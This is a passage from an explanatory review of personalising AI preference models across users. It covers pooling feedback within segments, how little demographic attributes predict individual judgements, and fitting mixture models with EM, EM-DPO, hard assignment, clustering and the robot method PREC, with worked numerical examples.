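The tests of the method used much richer data. One used 40 simulated users in eight segments, and the other used choices between summaries of Reddit posts, made by annotators with more than 1,000 choices each. With 100 to 1,000 choices per user, the method lost the least utility on both datasets. On the Reddit data, its loss was 82.8 percent smaller than the pooled model's and 86.2 percent smaller than the individual models'. On the simulated data, its lead over individual models was only 3.39 percent, and they became competitive once they used more than 80 percent of the data. Nobody knows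 the Reddit annotators' true preferences, so the researchers measured losses against a model fitted to the full dataset. They didn't compare the method with partial pooling, so the results don't show whether finding similar users was worth the extra effort.

A system can also collect more data by questioning the user. A second version of the method picks the comparisons that give the most information about the least-covered features. Starting with 20 percent of the Reddit data and adding 500 questions, this version lost 57.5 percent less utility than one that picked questions at random.

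### Gains within a known segment

*Black-Box Test-Time Personalization* (Ma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies how much users gain from sharing feedback when the system already knows which of them belong together. A language model writes several candidate answers to each question, and the system shows the user one and observes how much she likes it. The system's regret is the utility she loses over time when it doesn't show her the best candidate.

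Users belong to the same segment if they rank answers in the same order, even if some react more strongly than others. This requirement is looser than equal utilities but is enough for picking answers. The system pools the segment's feedback and scores new candidates by how much users liked similar answers.

Ma and colleagues proved that m users who share feedback for T rounds have about the same total regret as a single user with mT rounds. Up to logarithmic factors, no method can guarantee less. Under the most favourable assumption about how utilities are spread, and with few candidates per question, sharing divides the guaranteed total regret from learning separately by m raised to the power 2/(d + 2), where d is the number of dimensions in which answers differ. For eight users, that is a factor of 4 when d is 1, but only about 1.4 when d is 10, because few past answers are then close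 enough to a new candidate to help predict its utility.

In simulations with one-dimensional answers and segments of 2 to 16 users, sharing feedback within segments reduced total regret in every setting, and larger segments gained more. Another test used 2,000 real questions and eight artificial users in two segments, with preferences for styles such as concise or uplifting fixed in advance. Sharing feedback within known segments reduced total loss by 3 to 13 percent, depending on the number of candidates. When the system had to find the segments itself, its loss was at most 3 percent higher than with known segments.

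Lower total regret doesn't guarantee that every member of the segment benefits. Ma and colleagues found that users who react strongly bear a larger share of the regret, and can get a worse guarantee from sharing feedback with people who react weakly than from learning alone. Someone who likes all answers almost equally gives mostly noisy feedback and loses little when the system picks the wrong one, while a user who cares a great deal has to rely on the same pooled feedback and loses more from each mistake.

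## How much demographic groups tell about individual choices

Sharing data within a segment helps only if the system puts users in the right one, which is difficult when a user has made only two choices and impossible before she has made any. Demographic attributes seem to solve this problem. An app usually knows a new user's country, and she can give her age and education in a few seconds. The system can then start with the average preferences of people who share those attributes, and it puts a user in the wrong segment only if she misreports them.

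Outsiders can also audit demographic segments. A journalist who suspects that an assistant serves older people badly can recruit some and try it with them, but she couldn't do that for a segment that exists only as a pattern in a company's data. Many demographic groups also have political standing, since discrimination law refers to age, sex and ethnicity, and governments speak for countries. In Jury Learning, a method Gordon and colleagues published in 2022, whoever runs the system chooses the demographic make-up of a simulated jury, and the output reflects its members' predicted judgements. People can argue about whether half of such a jury should be women, but it's hard to imagine them arguing about the share of seats for a segment they know only by its number.

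Grouping users by demographic attributes puts almost none of them in the wrong segment, even if the attributes have nothing to do with what people want. But users within each segment may disagree nearly as much as the whole population does.

### From a group average to one person

The ecological fallacy is the mistake of inferring an individual's view from the average of a group they belong to. Suppose a developer sorts users into ten equally large age groups and finds that the share who prefer long answers rises by two percentage points per group, from 41 percent in the youngest to 59 percent in the oldest. The ten averages form a straight line on a chart, which can make age look like a better predictor of an individual's preference than it is.

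Age group averages are a poor guide to what an individual user prefers. A system that gives long answers to the five older groups and short answers to everyone else matches the preferences of 55 percent of users, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. Age accounts for only 1.3 percent of the variation between users. The averages are still correct, and a publisher could use them to decide how many copies of a long and a short edition to print for each age group.

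### Attributes compared with an identity number

Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, tested whether a language model can learn to predict individuals' judgements from their attributes. They combined five datasets in which people in the US had rated texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment. The combined data contain 147,297 ratings by 2,614 annotators and include each annotator's age, gender, race and education. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, with the kind of scoring layer used in reward models.

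The model received each text alone, with the annotator's attributes, with an arbitrary number identifying the annotator, or with both the attributes and the number. Because the same number appears on all of an annotator's ratings, the model can learn how that person tends to rate.

When the researchers tested the model on new texts but with annotators it had seen in training, attributes improved its predictions on all five tasks. The identity number improved them much more, and adding attributes to the number didn't help substantially further. For annotators who hadn't appeared in training, predictions using either were about as good as those from the text alone. This was expected for the identity number, since the model hadn't seen the new annotators' numbers before. But attributes should have helped if the model had learned anything general about how, say, people in their sixties read emails.

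Orlikowski and colleagues suspected that attributes had helped with familiar annotators because the model was using rare combinations to recognise individuals. The intimacy data include sixteen white women aged 18 to 24 with a college degree, but only one Pacific Islander man aged 45 to 49 with no education beyond high school, so those four attributes are enough to identify him.

To check this, the researchers compared annotators whose combination was unique in the test data with annotators who had the most common combinations. Attributes produced the largest gains for the unique annotators and no consistent gains for the others. If the model had been learning about groups, the common combinations should have gained at least as much, because it had seen more people with them. (The researchers mention another reading, in which people with rare profiles have had experiences that shape their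 judgements more strongly. Even so, a model couldn't use this for a new user whose combination it had never met.)

The comparison favors the identity number in one respect, because the model had plenty of ratings to learn from. Each annotator had made 40 to 50 in four of the tasks and about 350 in the safety task. An identity number would help much less for a user with few ratings. The test on new annotators is more relevant to such users, and attributes added almost nothing in that test.

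Findings differ between studies. Orlikowski and colleagues cite work by Fleisig and colleagues (2023) in which raters' attributes improved predictions of their individual ratings, while rater ID numbers made the predictions worse than those based on the text alone. The conflict might come from differences in the data or model design, but nobody has established the cause.

### How much of the disagreement attributes explain

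A disappointing result from a language model could be due to the model itself, so Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, also measured how much of people's disagreement about whether a text was offensive lay between demographic groups. They used three datasets in which several people had judged the same text, with an average of about 9 people per text in POPQUORN, 33 in D3CODE and 81 in DICES.

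No single attribute explained more than 6.2 percent of it. That maximum came from D3CODE, whose annotators live in 21 countries. The maximum was 2.6 percent in POPQUORN and 1.7 percent in DICES. Two annotators from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two from different groups, while overall agreement ranged from 63 to 71 percent.

Suppose people split evenly on a yes-or-no question and an attribute divides them into two equal groups. The attribute explains 6.2 percent of the variation if about 62 percent of one group and 38 percent of the other say yes. Someone who always guesses the group's majority answer is then right about 62 percent of the time instead of 50. If the attribute explains 1.7 percent, the guess is right about 56.5 percent of the time.

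These shares understate how much attributes reveal about stable preferences, because single judgements also contain noise that nothing could explain. In the earlier example with 100 users, a single choice has a variance of 1.25, of which 0.25 comes from differences between users and 1 from noise. The two segments account for 0.20 of that 1.25, or 16 percent. They would score well above the best demographic attribute, but by less than the 6.2 percent figure alone suggests.

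Suppose instead that the developer splits those users in half by an attribute that explains 6.2 percent. The variance left within each half is then about 0.17, and sampling noise adds 0.01, so the segment model's error is about 0.18, compared with 0.25 for the pooled model. With an attribute that explains 1.7 percent, the error is 0.23. Partial pooling reaches 0.17 after two choices per user, without any attributes. So even the strongest attribute on this scale would mainly help with users who have made no choices or only one.

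### Why groups are easier to predict than people

Wang and colleagues also gave language models the annotators' attributes and scored the models' predictions at three levels: each annotator's own judgement, the share of a demographic group that found a text offensive, and the share of all annotators who did. They tested nine models with prompts alone and trained four of them for the task. In one version, the model had to reason about how the annotator's background might affect their reaction to the text.

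| | Text only | With attributes | With attributes and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Individuals: balanced accuracy (higher is better)** | | | |
| Prompted models | 0.587 | 0.589 | 0.588 |
| Trained models | 0.583 | 0.580 | 0.565 |
| **Groups: squared error (lower is better)** | | | |
| Prompted models | 0.263 | 0.230 | 0.235 |
| Trained models | 0.198 | 0.179 | 0.181 |
| **All annotators: squared error (lower is better)** | | | |
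| Prompted models | 0.191 | 0.132 | 0.128 |
| Trained models | 0.120 | 0.095 | 0.075 |

Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to the texts an annotator found offensive and those they didn't, so guessing scores 0.5. By this measure, using annotators' attributes made almost no difference to predictions about individuals, and the trained models did slightly worse with them. But using the attributes reduced the error for groups by about a tenth and the error for all annotators by between a fifth and more than a third.

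A short derivation explains how both can be true. Let y be an annotator's judgement, with 1 for offensive and 0 for not offensive. It has two parts, y = p + ε. Here p is the probability that someone with these attributes finds the text offensive, and ε is everything else about the person and the occasion. Let ŷ be the model's prediction, and let a bar stand for the average over n annotators. If the ε terms are independent of each other and of the predictions, average zero and have variance σ², then:

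$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\bar{\hat{y}} - \bar{y})^2\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[(\bar{\hat{y}} - \bar{p})^2\right] + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

Attributes can reduce the first term on the right, which is the model's error about p. They can't reduce σ²/n, but averaging can, just as averaging a user's n choices reduced the noise in them to s/n.

Suppose σ² is 0.20 and attributes reduce the model's own error from 0.03 to 0.02. For one annotator, the total falls from 0.23 to 0.22, a 4 percent improvement that would be easy to miss. For the average of 40 annotators, it falls from 0.035 to 0.025, or 29 percent. As Wang and colleagues stress, the attributes are equally informative in both cases, and averaging only makes their contribution easier to see.

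Individual variation, ε, hides the useful result when the aim is to estimate how many people in a country would find an answer offensive. But for an assistant that serves one user, n is always 1, and ε is most of what the assistant needs to predict.

Some of the improvement also has little to do with differences between groups. The error fell most in the average over all annotators, where such differences largely cancel out. One reason is that the models predicted more disagreement when they were given attributes. The text-only versions estimated that fewer than 10 percent of people would find a text offensive for 37.1 percent of texts. With attributes and reasoning, this fell to 25.6 percent of texts, closer to the true figure of 16.8 percent.

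Adding annotators' attributes may also have lowered the error just by making the predictions vary. A model trained only on the text gives the same yes or no for every annotator, so it predicts that either nobody or everybody is offended. If 40 percent are offended and it predicts 0, its squared error is 0.16. A model that predicts yes for a random fifth of the annotators has a squared error of only 0.04, even though it uses no information about them.

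Still, when the models reasoned about attributes, they could predict to some extent which groups find texts more offensive in general. They were much worse at predicting how a group reacts to a particular text. Annotators in Japan, for example, called texts offensive less often than average, but a text on a historically sensitive topic could reverse that. The prompted models beat chance by less than 4 percentage points at predicting such departures from a group's usual tendency, and the trained models didn't reliably beat chance.

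### Evidence that attributes do help

Studying attributes one at a time might miss patterns that appear only in combination. In *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) trained a model on full combinations of attributes, including education, age, gender, race, sexuality and political ideology. Training moves two annotators' profiles closer together when they give the same text the same label, and further apart when they disagree.

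The researchers measured the model's predictions of individual labels by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. On hate speech, the model scored 0.725, compared with 0.415 for a model that saw only the text and 0.608 for a model with a separate output for each annotator but no attributes. On toxic comments, the three models scored 0.645, 0.486 and 0.543, in the same order. Most annotators had only about 20 training labels or fewer, which left little data for each separate output. This fits the suspicion that knowing who the annotator is helps less when each person has few labels.

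Much of the full model's lead over the text-only model seems to come from the choice of comparison. The text-only model learned from majority labels but was tested on individual ones. Its low score also depended on the software that turned the text into numbers. With two common alternatives, BERT and RoBERTa, the text-only model reached about 0.70 on hate speech, and the full model's lead shrank to about 1 point. On toxic comments, the full model still led by 3 to 4 points.

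Zhang and Çöltekin also tested their model on familiar annotators, because they split their data by text and 2,315 of the 2,316 hate-speech annotators appear in the training data. The study's long list of attributes identifies people even more precisely than the four that Orlikowski and colleagues used, so the model may be recognising individuals rather than learning about groups.

They also ranked the attributes by how often an annotator's 50 nearest neighbours in the trained model shared them, compared with chance. Education ranked highest, at 2.6 times chance on hate speech and 2.9 times on toxic comments. For race, the ratios were 1.2 and 1.4. Education's top rank is weak evidence that it matters most. Two random annotators have the same gender about half the time, so the ratio for gender can't exceed 2, while the ratio for education could reach about 4. The model also builds the profiles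 from these attributes, which pushes most ratios above 1.

A stronger case comes from Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*. Their model, DEM-MoE, contains several small networks called experts. For each rating, it picks a few of them based on the text, the annotator and the annotator's attributes. (Despite the similar name, this "mixture of experts" is not a mixture model that assigns people to unseen segments.)

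DEM-MoE had the lowest error for every demographic group on a large toxicity dataset, and for most groups on offensiveness and on ratings of how doctors talk to patients. Annotators disagree a lot on these tasks. On the safety data, where demographic attributes are weak predictors of the ratings, DEM-MoE did worse than a language model trained using Orlikowski and colleagues' approach.

DEM-MoE also learns a separate representation of each annotator, and on four of the five datasets between 85 and 92 percent of annotators appear in both the training and test data. Many annotators also have a nearly unique combination of attributes. The 262 offensiveness annotators have 177 combinations among them, and the 589 people who rated doctors have 478. A good part of those results could therefore come from identifying individuals.

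This explanation is less convincing for the toxicity data, where the overlap is 40 percent and an average of about seven annotators share each combination. However, Jury Learning also used identities and attributes and did much worse on the same data, so at least some of DEM-MoE's lead must come from its design. The result also didn't hold when Wang and colleagues ran DEM-MoE on their three datasets with yes-or-no labels, where its balanced accuracy for individuals was 0.505, barely better than guessing.

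The effects of ethnicity and politics are clearest for particular kinds of text. In studies cited by Zhang and Çöltekin, Larimore and colleagues (2021) found that white and non-white annotators rated racist language differently, and Sap and colleagues (2022) found that conservative annotators were more likely to rate African American English as toxic. Orlikowski and colleagues note that effects seem strongest when a text concerns the annotator's own group, as when LGBTQ annotators judge homophobic content.

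An attribute can therefore matter a lot for a few texts and very little on average. In the extreme case, it explains 30 percent of the disagreement on one text in twenty and none on the rest, an average of 1.5 percent if people disagree equally about all texts. A developer who used attributes only for topics where they had proved informative could keep most of the benefit and avoid many false assumptions about users.

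### From judging texts to choosing answers

In all these studies, people judged texts. A user who chooses between two AI answers is saying what she wants, and her background may affect that more or less than it affects her sense of what is offensive. The two answers may also differ only in ways unrelated to her background.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) studied choices between AI answers directly in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. They surveyed 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India, using nationally representative samples. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or writing help, and chose one of four answers to each. Two of the answers leaned towards opposite values, one was balanced, and one was the default output of a Llama model.

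Most of the prompts tested one of two contrasts: traditional against secular-rational values, or an emphasis on security and survival against self-expression. These contrasts explained little of the variation between countries in people's preferred answers, although the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel had identified them as the main dimensions of cultural variation in the World Values Survey. In all five countries, the typical person was close to balanced on both contrasts, but a substantial number of people favored each combination of values.

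Ordinary preference data could easily miss this disagreement. When Zhang and colleagues put the same prompts to 21 language models in English, all of them leaned towards secular and self-expression values. In 60 to 80 percent of cases, four sampled answers included no traditional answer or no survival-oriented one.

Suppose a user writes that she is struggling with a loss. Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others would like a secular one. If all four candidate replies are secular, religious and non-religious users can choose only by length or tone, and their preferences will look alike in the data. So when demographic groups make the same choices, the reason may be that the answers were too similar, rather than that the groups want the same things. The survey avoided this problem because the researchers made sure the answers differed in values, so a lack of such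 differences can't explain why the countries looked so similar.

When the same researchers asked one model to write four answers that represent diverse values, the share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15 to 60 percent, and the share with a survival-oriented answer rose from 30 to 53 percent. They used this method to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. The median annotator made 67 comparisons, against 19 in PRISM, so researchers can compare how well a person's country and her own earlier choices predict what she chooses.

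*PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) at first seems to contradict the survey. It starts from the Integrated Values Survey, which covers 156,658 people in 92 countries. For 500 respondents from India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe, a simple classifier identified people's countries from their answers 89.4 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent by chance.

However, guessing a person's country from many answers is much easier than guessing one answer from their country. Suppose that, on each of 100 unrelated yes-or-no questions, 55 percent of people in one country give a certain answer and 45 percent in another do. Knowing a person's country raises the chance of predicting a single answer correctly from 50 percent to only 55 percent. But someone who sees all 100 answers can guess the country correctly about 84 percent of the time, because many small differences add up.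 Countries can therefore be easy to tell apart even when people within each one disagree widely. The two studies also have only two countries in common, and questions about values probably divide countries more than requests for travel tips do.

PLURAL is a synthetic dataset. Language models turned the survey answers of 2,000 people in 20 countries into about 500,000 examples, each with a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one. A classifier could identify a respondent's country from these examples 78.0 percent of the time in the five-country test. However, the models had each respondent's demographic profile when they generated the examples, so some of this accuracy may come from local references rather than values. Because no person made the choices in the dataset, it can't show how well country predicts what real users choose.

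It may still help with country-level averages. Agarwal and colleagues trained a separate version of a Llama model on the examples from each of the five countries and compared its answers with that country's scores in GLOBE, a separate study of cultural values among managers. Training reduced the average error by 15.7 percent (Japan) to 27.7 percent (India). In a blind test in India, Brazil and Japan, evaluators favoured the trained model over the original with an overall probability of 66 percent, although the result for Brazil alone wasn't statistically significant.

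The evaluators judged which answer was more typical of values commonly held in their country. Agarwal and colleagues chose this question to measure national tendencies rather than personal agreement, and they warn that a model that defaults to the typical values of a user's country risks stereotyping her. An evaluator who found an answer "quintessentially Indian", as one did, could still prefer the other answer for herself.

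## Inferring segments from choices with a mixture model

Since demographic segments seem to reveal little about individual users' choices, a developer can look for segments in the choices themselves. This creates a circular problem, because assigning users to segments requires knowing what each segment prefers, and learning that requires knowing who belongs to it.

Trying every division of users into segments is impractical, since there are about 6 × 10²⁹ ways to split even 100 users into two segments. The usual solution is to guess what each segment prefers, work out which segment each user probably belongs to, use that to improve the guess, and repeat. A mixture model defines what makes one guess better than another.

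### The mixture likelihood

In a mixture model with K unseen segments, segment k contains a share π_k of the users and has its own utilities. These give a probability P_k(c) for any choice c, for instance through the Bradley–Terry formula. If user i's choices are c_i1, c_i2 and so on, a member of segment k would make all of them with probability L_ik, the product of the separate probabilities. Since nobody knows the user's segment, the model averages L_ik over the segments, and then multiplies the averages for all users:

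$$L = \prod_i \sum_k \pi_k L_{ik}, \qquad L_{ik} = \prod_j P_k(c_{ij})$$

Fitting the model means finding the shares and utilities that maximize the likelihood L. Taking the product over a user's choices assumes those choices are independent given her segment, so this basic version does not allow for differences between members of a segment.

Researchers who study consumer choice call this a latent-class model, where "latent" means unobserved. Kamakura and Russell used an early example in 1989 to find segments. Their model linked the pattern of switching between brands to how strongly each brand's sales respond to its own price and its competitors' prices. Later marketing researchers fitted similar models to supermarket scanner records and jointly estimated each segment's size, members and response to prices.

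### Expectation-maximisation

The standard way to fit a mixture model is the expectation-maximisation algorithm, or EM, which Dempster, Laird and Rubin described in general form in 1977. It works as follows:

1. Choose starting values for the segments' shares and utilities.
2. Compute each user's membership probabilities from the current values (the expectation step).
3. Update the shares and utilities, using the membership probabilities as weights (the maximisation step).
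4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the likelihood barely rises.

The membership probability of user i in segment k follows from Bayes' rule:

$$\gamma_{ik} = \frac{\pi_k L_{ik}}{\sum_l \pi_l L_{il}}$$

In step 3, the new share of segment k is the average of γ_ik over all users. To update the segment's utilities, the algorithm fits a pooled model to all users' choices, weighting each of user i's choices by γ_ik.

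Suppose that members of segment A pick short answers with probability 0.8 and members of segment B with probability 0.3, and that the two segments start with equal shares. Two users have made three choices each:

| | Choices | Probability under A | Probability under B | Membership probability for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | short, short, long | 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128 | 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.063 | 0.67 |
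| User 2 | long, long, short | 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032 | 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.147 | 0.18 |

User 1's probability of belonging to segment A is 0.128/(0.128 + 0.063) = 0.67, because the equal shares cancel. The new share of segment A is the average of 0.67 and 0.18, or 0.42.

User 1 picked two short answers and user 2 picked one, so segment A gets a weighted total of 0.67 × 2 + 0.18 × 1 = 1.52 short answers. Its weighted total of choices is 3 × (0.67 + 0.18) = 2.55, so its new probability of picking a short answer is 1.52 / 2.55, or about 0.60. The same calculation for segment B, with weights 0.33 and 0.82, gives about 0.43. With these values, the likelihood of all six choices rises from 0.0085 to 0.0148.

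The two segments have moved closer together, and another round brings them to 0.53 and 0.48. They end up at 0.5 each, so the algorithm has found no evidence of two segments. This is correct for these data, because the likelihood would be 0.0156 if both users tossed a fair coin, and no mixture of segments gives a higher one.

With more users, the algorithm can detect real segments. Suppose 1,000 users make three choices each, and half belong to A and half to B. On average, about 445 will pick the same length all three times. If everyone picked short answers with the overall probability of 0.55, only about 260 would. This surplus of consistent users moves the algorithm's estimates for the two segments apart. Starting from probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the estimates reach 0.68 and 0.41 after one round and 0.72 and 0.36 after two, and continue towards 0.8 and 0.3.

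A round of EM can't lower the likelihood. For any positive weights q_ik that add up to 1 for each user:

$$\log \sum_k \pi_k L_{ik} \;\geq\; \sum_k q_{ik} \log \frac{\pi_k L_{ik}}{q_{ik}}$$

The two sides are equal when the weights are the membership probabilities, so step 2 makes the right-hand side equal to the log-likelihood. Step 3 then raises the right-hand side by changing the shares and utilities. Because the log-likelihood is never below the right-hand side, it must rise by at least as much.

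### Why a user's choices must stay linked

The surplus of consistent users is visible only when choices are linked to user IDs. Without IDs, the data show only that users chose short answers 55 percent of the time, which one segment explains as well as two.

The algorithm still produces segments from unlinked data, but they are meaningless. If we treat the six choices in the worked example as coming from six different people, one round gives segments that pick short answers with probabilities 0.77 and 0.26. The algorithm then stops, because these segments already reproduce the overall rate of 50 percent. If it starts from 0.9 and 0.1 instead, the probabilities don't change. In both cases, the difference between the segments comes entirely from the starting values.

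### Training one language model per segment

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, apply these steps to language models. Their method, EM-DPO, builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on people's choices without a separate reward model. DPO reads an answer's utility off the language model itself. For segment k, the utility of answer y to prompt x is, up to a constant that cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared:

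$$u_k(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{p_k(y \mid x)}{p_0(y \mid x)}$$

Here p_k is the probability that the segment's model writes the answer, p_0 is the same probability for the starting model, and β sets the penalty for drifting from the starting model. An answer has a high utility if training has made it much more probable.

The inputs are a starting language model, the number of segments K, and a set of choices with user IDs. EM-DPO makes K copies of the model and gives the segments equal shares. In each round, it computes how probable each copy makes a user's choices and turns the results into membership probabilities with the formula above. It then trains every copy on all the choices, weighting each choice by the user's membership probability for that segment. If user 1 belongs to A with probability 0.67, her choices count for two thirds in training A's model and one third in training B's.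 The outputs are K language models and every user's membership probabilities. (A further algorithm merges the models into one, for use when a user's segment is unknown.)

A single choice may be only weak evidence of segment membership. Suppose training has made short answers twice as probable and long answers half as probable in A's model, and has done the reverse in B's. With β = 0.1, the value used in the experiments, the probability of choosing the short answer is only 0.53 under A's model and 0.47 under B's. But the likelihood ratios multiply across choices, so 32 short choices in a row favour A by 84 to 1.

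The formula assumes that users in different segments are equally likely to see any given prompt. This is reasonable when a company assigns prompts to annotators at random. When users write their own prompts, what they ask about is evidence about their segment, but EM-DPO does not use this evidence.

Chidambaram and colleagues tested the method on simulated users from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan. Each of 1,500 training users answered 32 poll questions at random, following the distribution of answers in their country, and the simulation marked another answer to each question as rejected. The table shows how often each method ranked the preferred answer first for users from each country:

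| | Britain | Indonesia | Mexico | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pooled model | 68.1% | 73.2% | 75.4% | 75.4% |
| EM-DPO | 71.0% | 71.5% | 74.7% | 76.7% |
| Separate models, with countries known | 70.3% | 74.0% | 73.8% | 77.9% |

EM-DPO beat the pooled model in two countries and lost in the other two. It produced a wider average utility gap between preferred and rejected answers in all four, but a wider gap can just mean a model is more confident. The comparison also favours EM-DPO, because the researchers used the test data to pick the best of its models for each country. A real system would have to use a person's own choices to pick a model for them.

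Knowing the countries didn't help much either. It raised average accuracy across the four from 73.0 to 74.0 percent, so even a method that recovered the countries perfectly would have improved accuracy only slightly. The test shows that EM-DPO can train several language models together, but it is weak evidence that the segments improve predictions.

### Hard assignment

EM uses soft assignment, since each user counts partly towards every segment. The simpler alternative is hard assignment, which puts each user entirely in the segment that best explains her choices. Park and colleagues took this approach for language models in 2024, adapting an algorithm from federated learning. In the notation above, their method looks for the utilities that maximise

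$$\sum_i \max_k \log L_{ik}$$

Hard assignment uses each user's choices to train only one segment's model, which reduces the amount of training, but it treats a membership probability of 0.67 as certainty. In the worked example, it assigns user 1 to segment A and user 2 to segment B, so the new probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3. The next round changes nothing, and the method ends with two distinct segments, whereas EM correctly finds none.

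Hard assignment also exaggerates the difference between segments that do exist. In the population of 1,000 users, it puts everyone who picked at least two short answers in A and everyone else in B. The estimated probabilities of picking a short answer are then 0.83 in A and 0.20 in B, while the true ones are 0.8 and 0.3. About 16 percent of users are put in the wrong segment. The problem fades as users make more choices, because their membership probabilities approach 0 or 1 and the two kinds of assignment agree.

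Park and colleagues tested hard assignment on choices between summaries of Reddit posts. They divided five annotators, each with 5,373 training choices, into two segments. The segment models predicted new choices better than a pooled model, and the difference was statistically significant for Llama 3 8B. The test provides little evidence about finding segments among many users with few choices each.

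### Clustering users before fitting the models

A developer can also avoid the circular problem by summarising each user's choices in a list of numbers, clustering users with similar lists, and then fitting a model to each cluster. However, it is hard to find a summary that isn't mostly noise.

Wu, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons*, studied users who compare items from a shared catalogue. The obvious way to summarize a user's choices is a vector with one entry for each pair of items, which is 1 or −1 depending on which item she chose, and 0 if she didn't compare them. With 1,200 items there are 719,400 pairs, and a user will have compared few of them, so two users with identical preferences may not have compared any of the same pairs.

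They solve this by counting each item's net wins, which are the number of times the user preferred it to another item minus the number of times she preferred another item to it. If she picks X over Y, X over Z and Z over Y, her net wins are 2 for X, 0 for Z and −2 for Y. This reduces the 719,400 entries to 1,200. It loses little, because for a fixed set of comparisons from one segment, the net wins contain all the information in the choices about Bradley–Terry utilities. Wu and colleagues show that, after suitable scaling, using net wins keeps segments about as far apart as before but divides the noise by roughly the square root of the number of items, here about 35.

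A further step, spectral clustering, removes more noise by keeping only the few directions in which users' net wins vary most. The method then clusters the users and fits a Bradley–Terry model to each cluster. With r segments and about as many items as users, each user has to make roughly r² comparisons, multiplied by powers of the logarithm of the number of items. With that many comparisons, the share of users in the wrong cluster is at most 1/log n for n users. This bound shrinks slowly and is still 14 percent for 1,200 users.

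The fitted utilities stay close to the true ones if only a few users are in the wrong cluster. In Wu and colleagues' analysis, finding the clusters takes more comparisons than estimating their utilities to the same accuracy.

In simulations with 1,200 users and 1,200 items, clustering by net wins needed far fewer comparisons than spectral clustering of the full list of pairs. K-means, a common algorithm that groups users around central points, never came close to finding the segments when applied to the full list. But the simulations drew each segment's utilities independently, so the segments agreed on items only by chance. Real groups of people agree about many things, which makes them harder to tell apart. Clustering by net wins also requires many users to judge the same items, whereas a language model may write new answers for each user.

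Embeddings make it possible to compare users without shared items. An embedding is a short list of numbers that a model learns to represent something, such as a text or a user. Chidambaram and colleagues compared EM-DPO with a method that averages the embeddings of the answers each user preferred, groups users by applying K-means to these averages, and trains a language model on each cluster. This method's accuracy was within one percentage point of EM-DPO's in all four countries, so repeatedly updating the segments improved accuracy by almost nothing in that test.

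In *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026) instead learned an embedding for each user while training a reward model on Reddit summaries. They divided 21 annotators into two groups by their embeddings and trained a reward model for each group. The group models picked the preferred summary 53.2 and 52.7 percent of the time, compared with 52.1 percent for a single model, all only slightly better than the 50 percent expected from guessing.

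Their groups may also be largely noise. When each embedding had eight numbers, the highest reported similarity between two annotators was 0.80, where 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction. Among the 210 possible pairs of the 21 annotators, random embeddings of that size would produce about one that similar. Embeddings trained on too little data can always yield clusters, even if the users have nothing in common.

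### Grouping users who judged different items

*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, July 2026) combines a shared embedding with the alternating steps of EM. Its method, PREC, is for robots, such as walking aids, that have to suit many users. Each user watches a different set of short movement clips and labels each one good or bad. Because these labels are not pairwise choices, the model applies the logistic function to a single clip's score to get the probability of a "good" label.

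PREC first learns to represent movements by training a network on all the clips, without labels, to predict how the robot's position and motion will change from one moment to the next. It then freezes this network and adds a small reward model for each segment on top. Because every segment's reward model can score any clip, PREC can compare users who have seen no clips in common.

The method assigns users to segments with what Kim and colleagues call leaky EM, a compromise between hard and soft assignment. Each user's labels get full weight in her most probable segment and a weight of 0.05 in every other segment. In the worked example, this would produce probabilities of 0.65 and 0.35, compared with 0.67 and 0.33 for hard assignment and 0.60 and 0.43 for soft assignment.

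The leak matters most for small segments. If 2 of 30 users belong to a segment, the other 28 together carry as much weight as 1.4 members, or about 41 percent of the total. If 15 belong, the others carry only about 5 percent. The leak therefore acts like partial pooling between segments.

Leaky EM has a weaker guarantee than ordinary EM. With fixed shares, it never lowers the right-hand side of the inequality above. But its weights differ from the true membership probabilities, so the two sides are no longer equal and the likelihood itself can fall.

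Kim and colleagues tested PREC on four simulated walking robots and 30 scripted users, who weighed features such as stability and energy efficiency differently. They evaluated the segments with the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when users are much closer to their own segment than to the nearest other one. With 50 labels per user and two segments, PREC scored 0.64 and the best alternative 0.62. With five segments, PREC scored 0.54 and the best alternative 0.27, even though that method was given the features the users cared about.

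The alternatives summarised or modelled each user separately before clustering, so errors about individual users carried over into the segments. PREC instead updates its assignment of users to segments as it learns from everyone in a segment. This seems to be its main advantage over clustering first, especially when there are many segments and few users.

The researchers also trained a policy, the rule that controls the robot's movements, for each segment and measured how satisfied users were with it. On one robot, they varied the number of labels per user from 10 to 500. With 10 to 50 labels, PREC generally did much better than a pooled policy or individual policies, although the pooled policy did about as well as PREC for the least satisfied 30 percent of users. With 500 labels, individual policies produced the highest average satisfaction. These results fit the trade-off between noise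 and disagreement, but they come from scripted users on a single robot.

Compared with hard assignment, the leak raised average satisfaction by 1 to 7 percent across the four robots. Without the network that represents movements, the leak lowered average satisfaction on two of the robots. Kim and colleagues argue that fully soft assignment, as in ordinary EM, would blur the boundaries between segments, but they didn't test it, so it's unclear whether the leak is better.

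### Starting values and local optima

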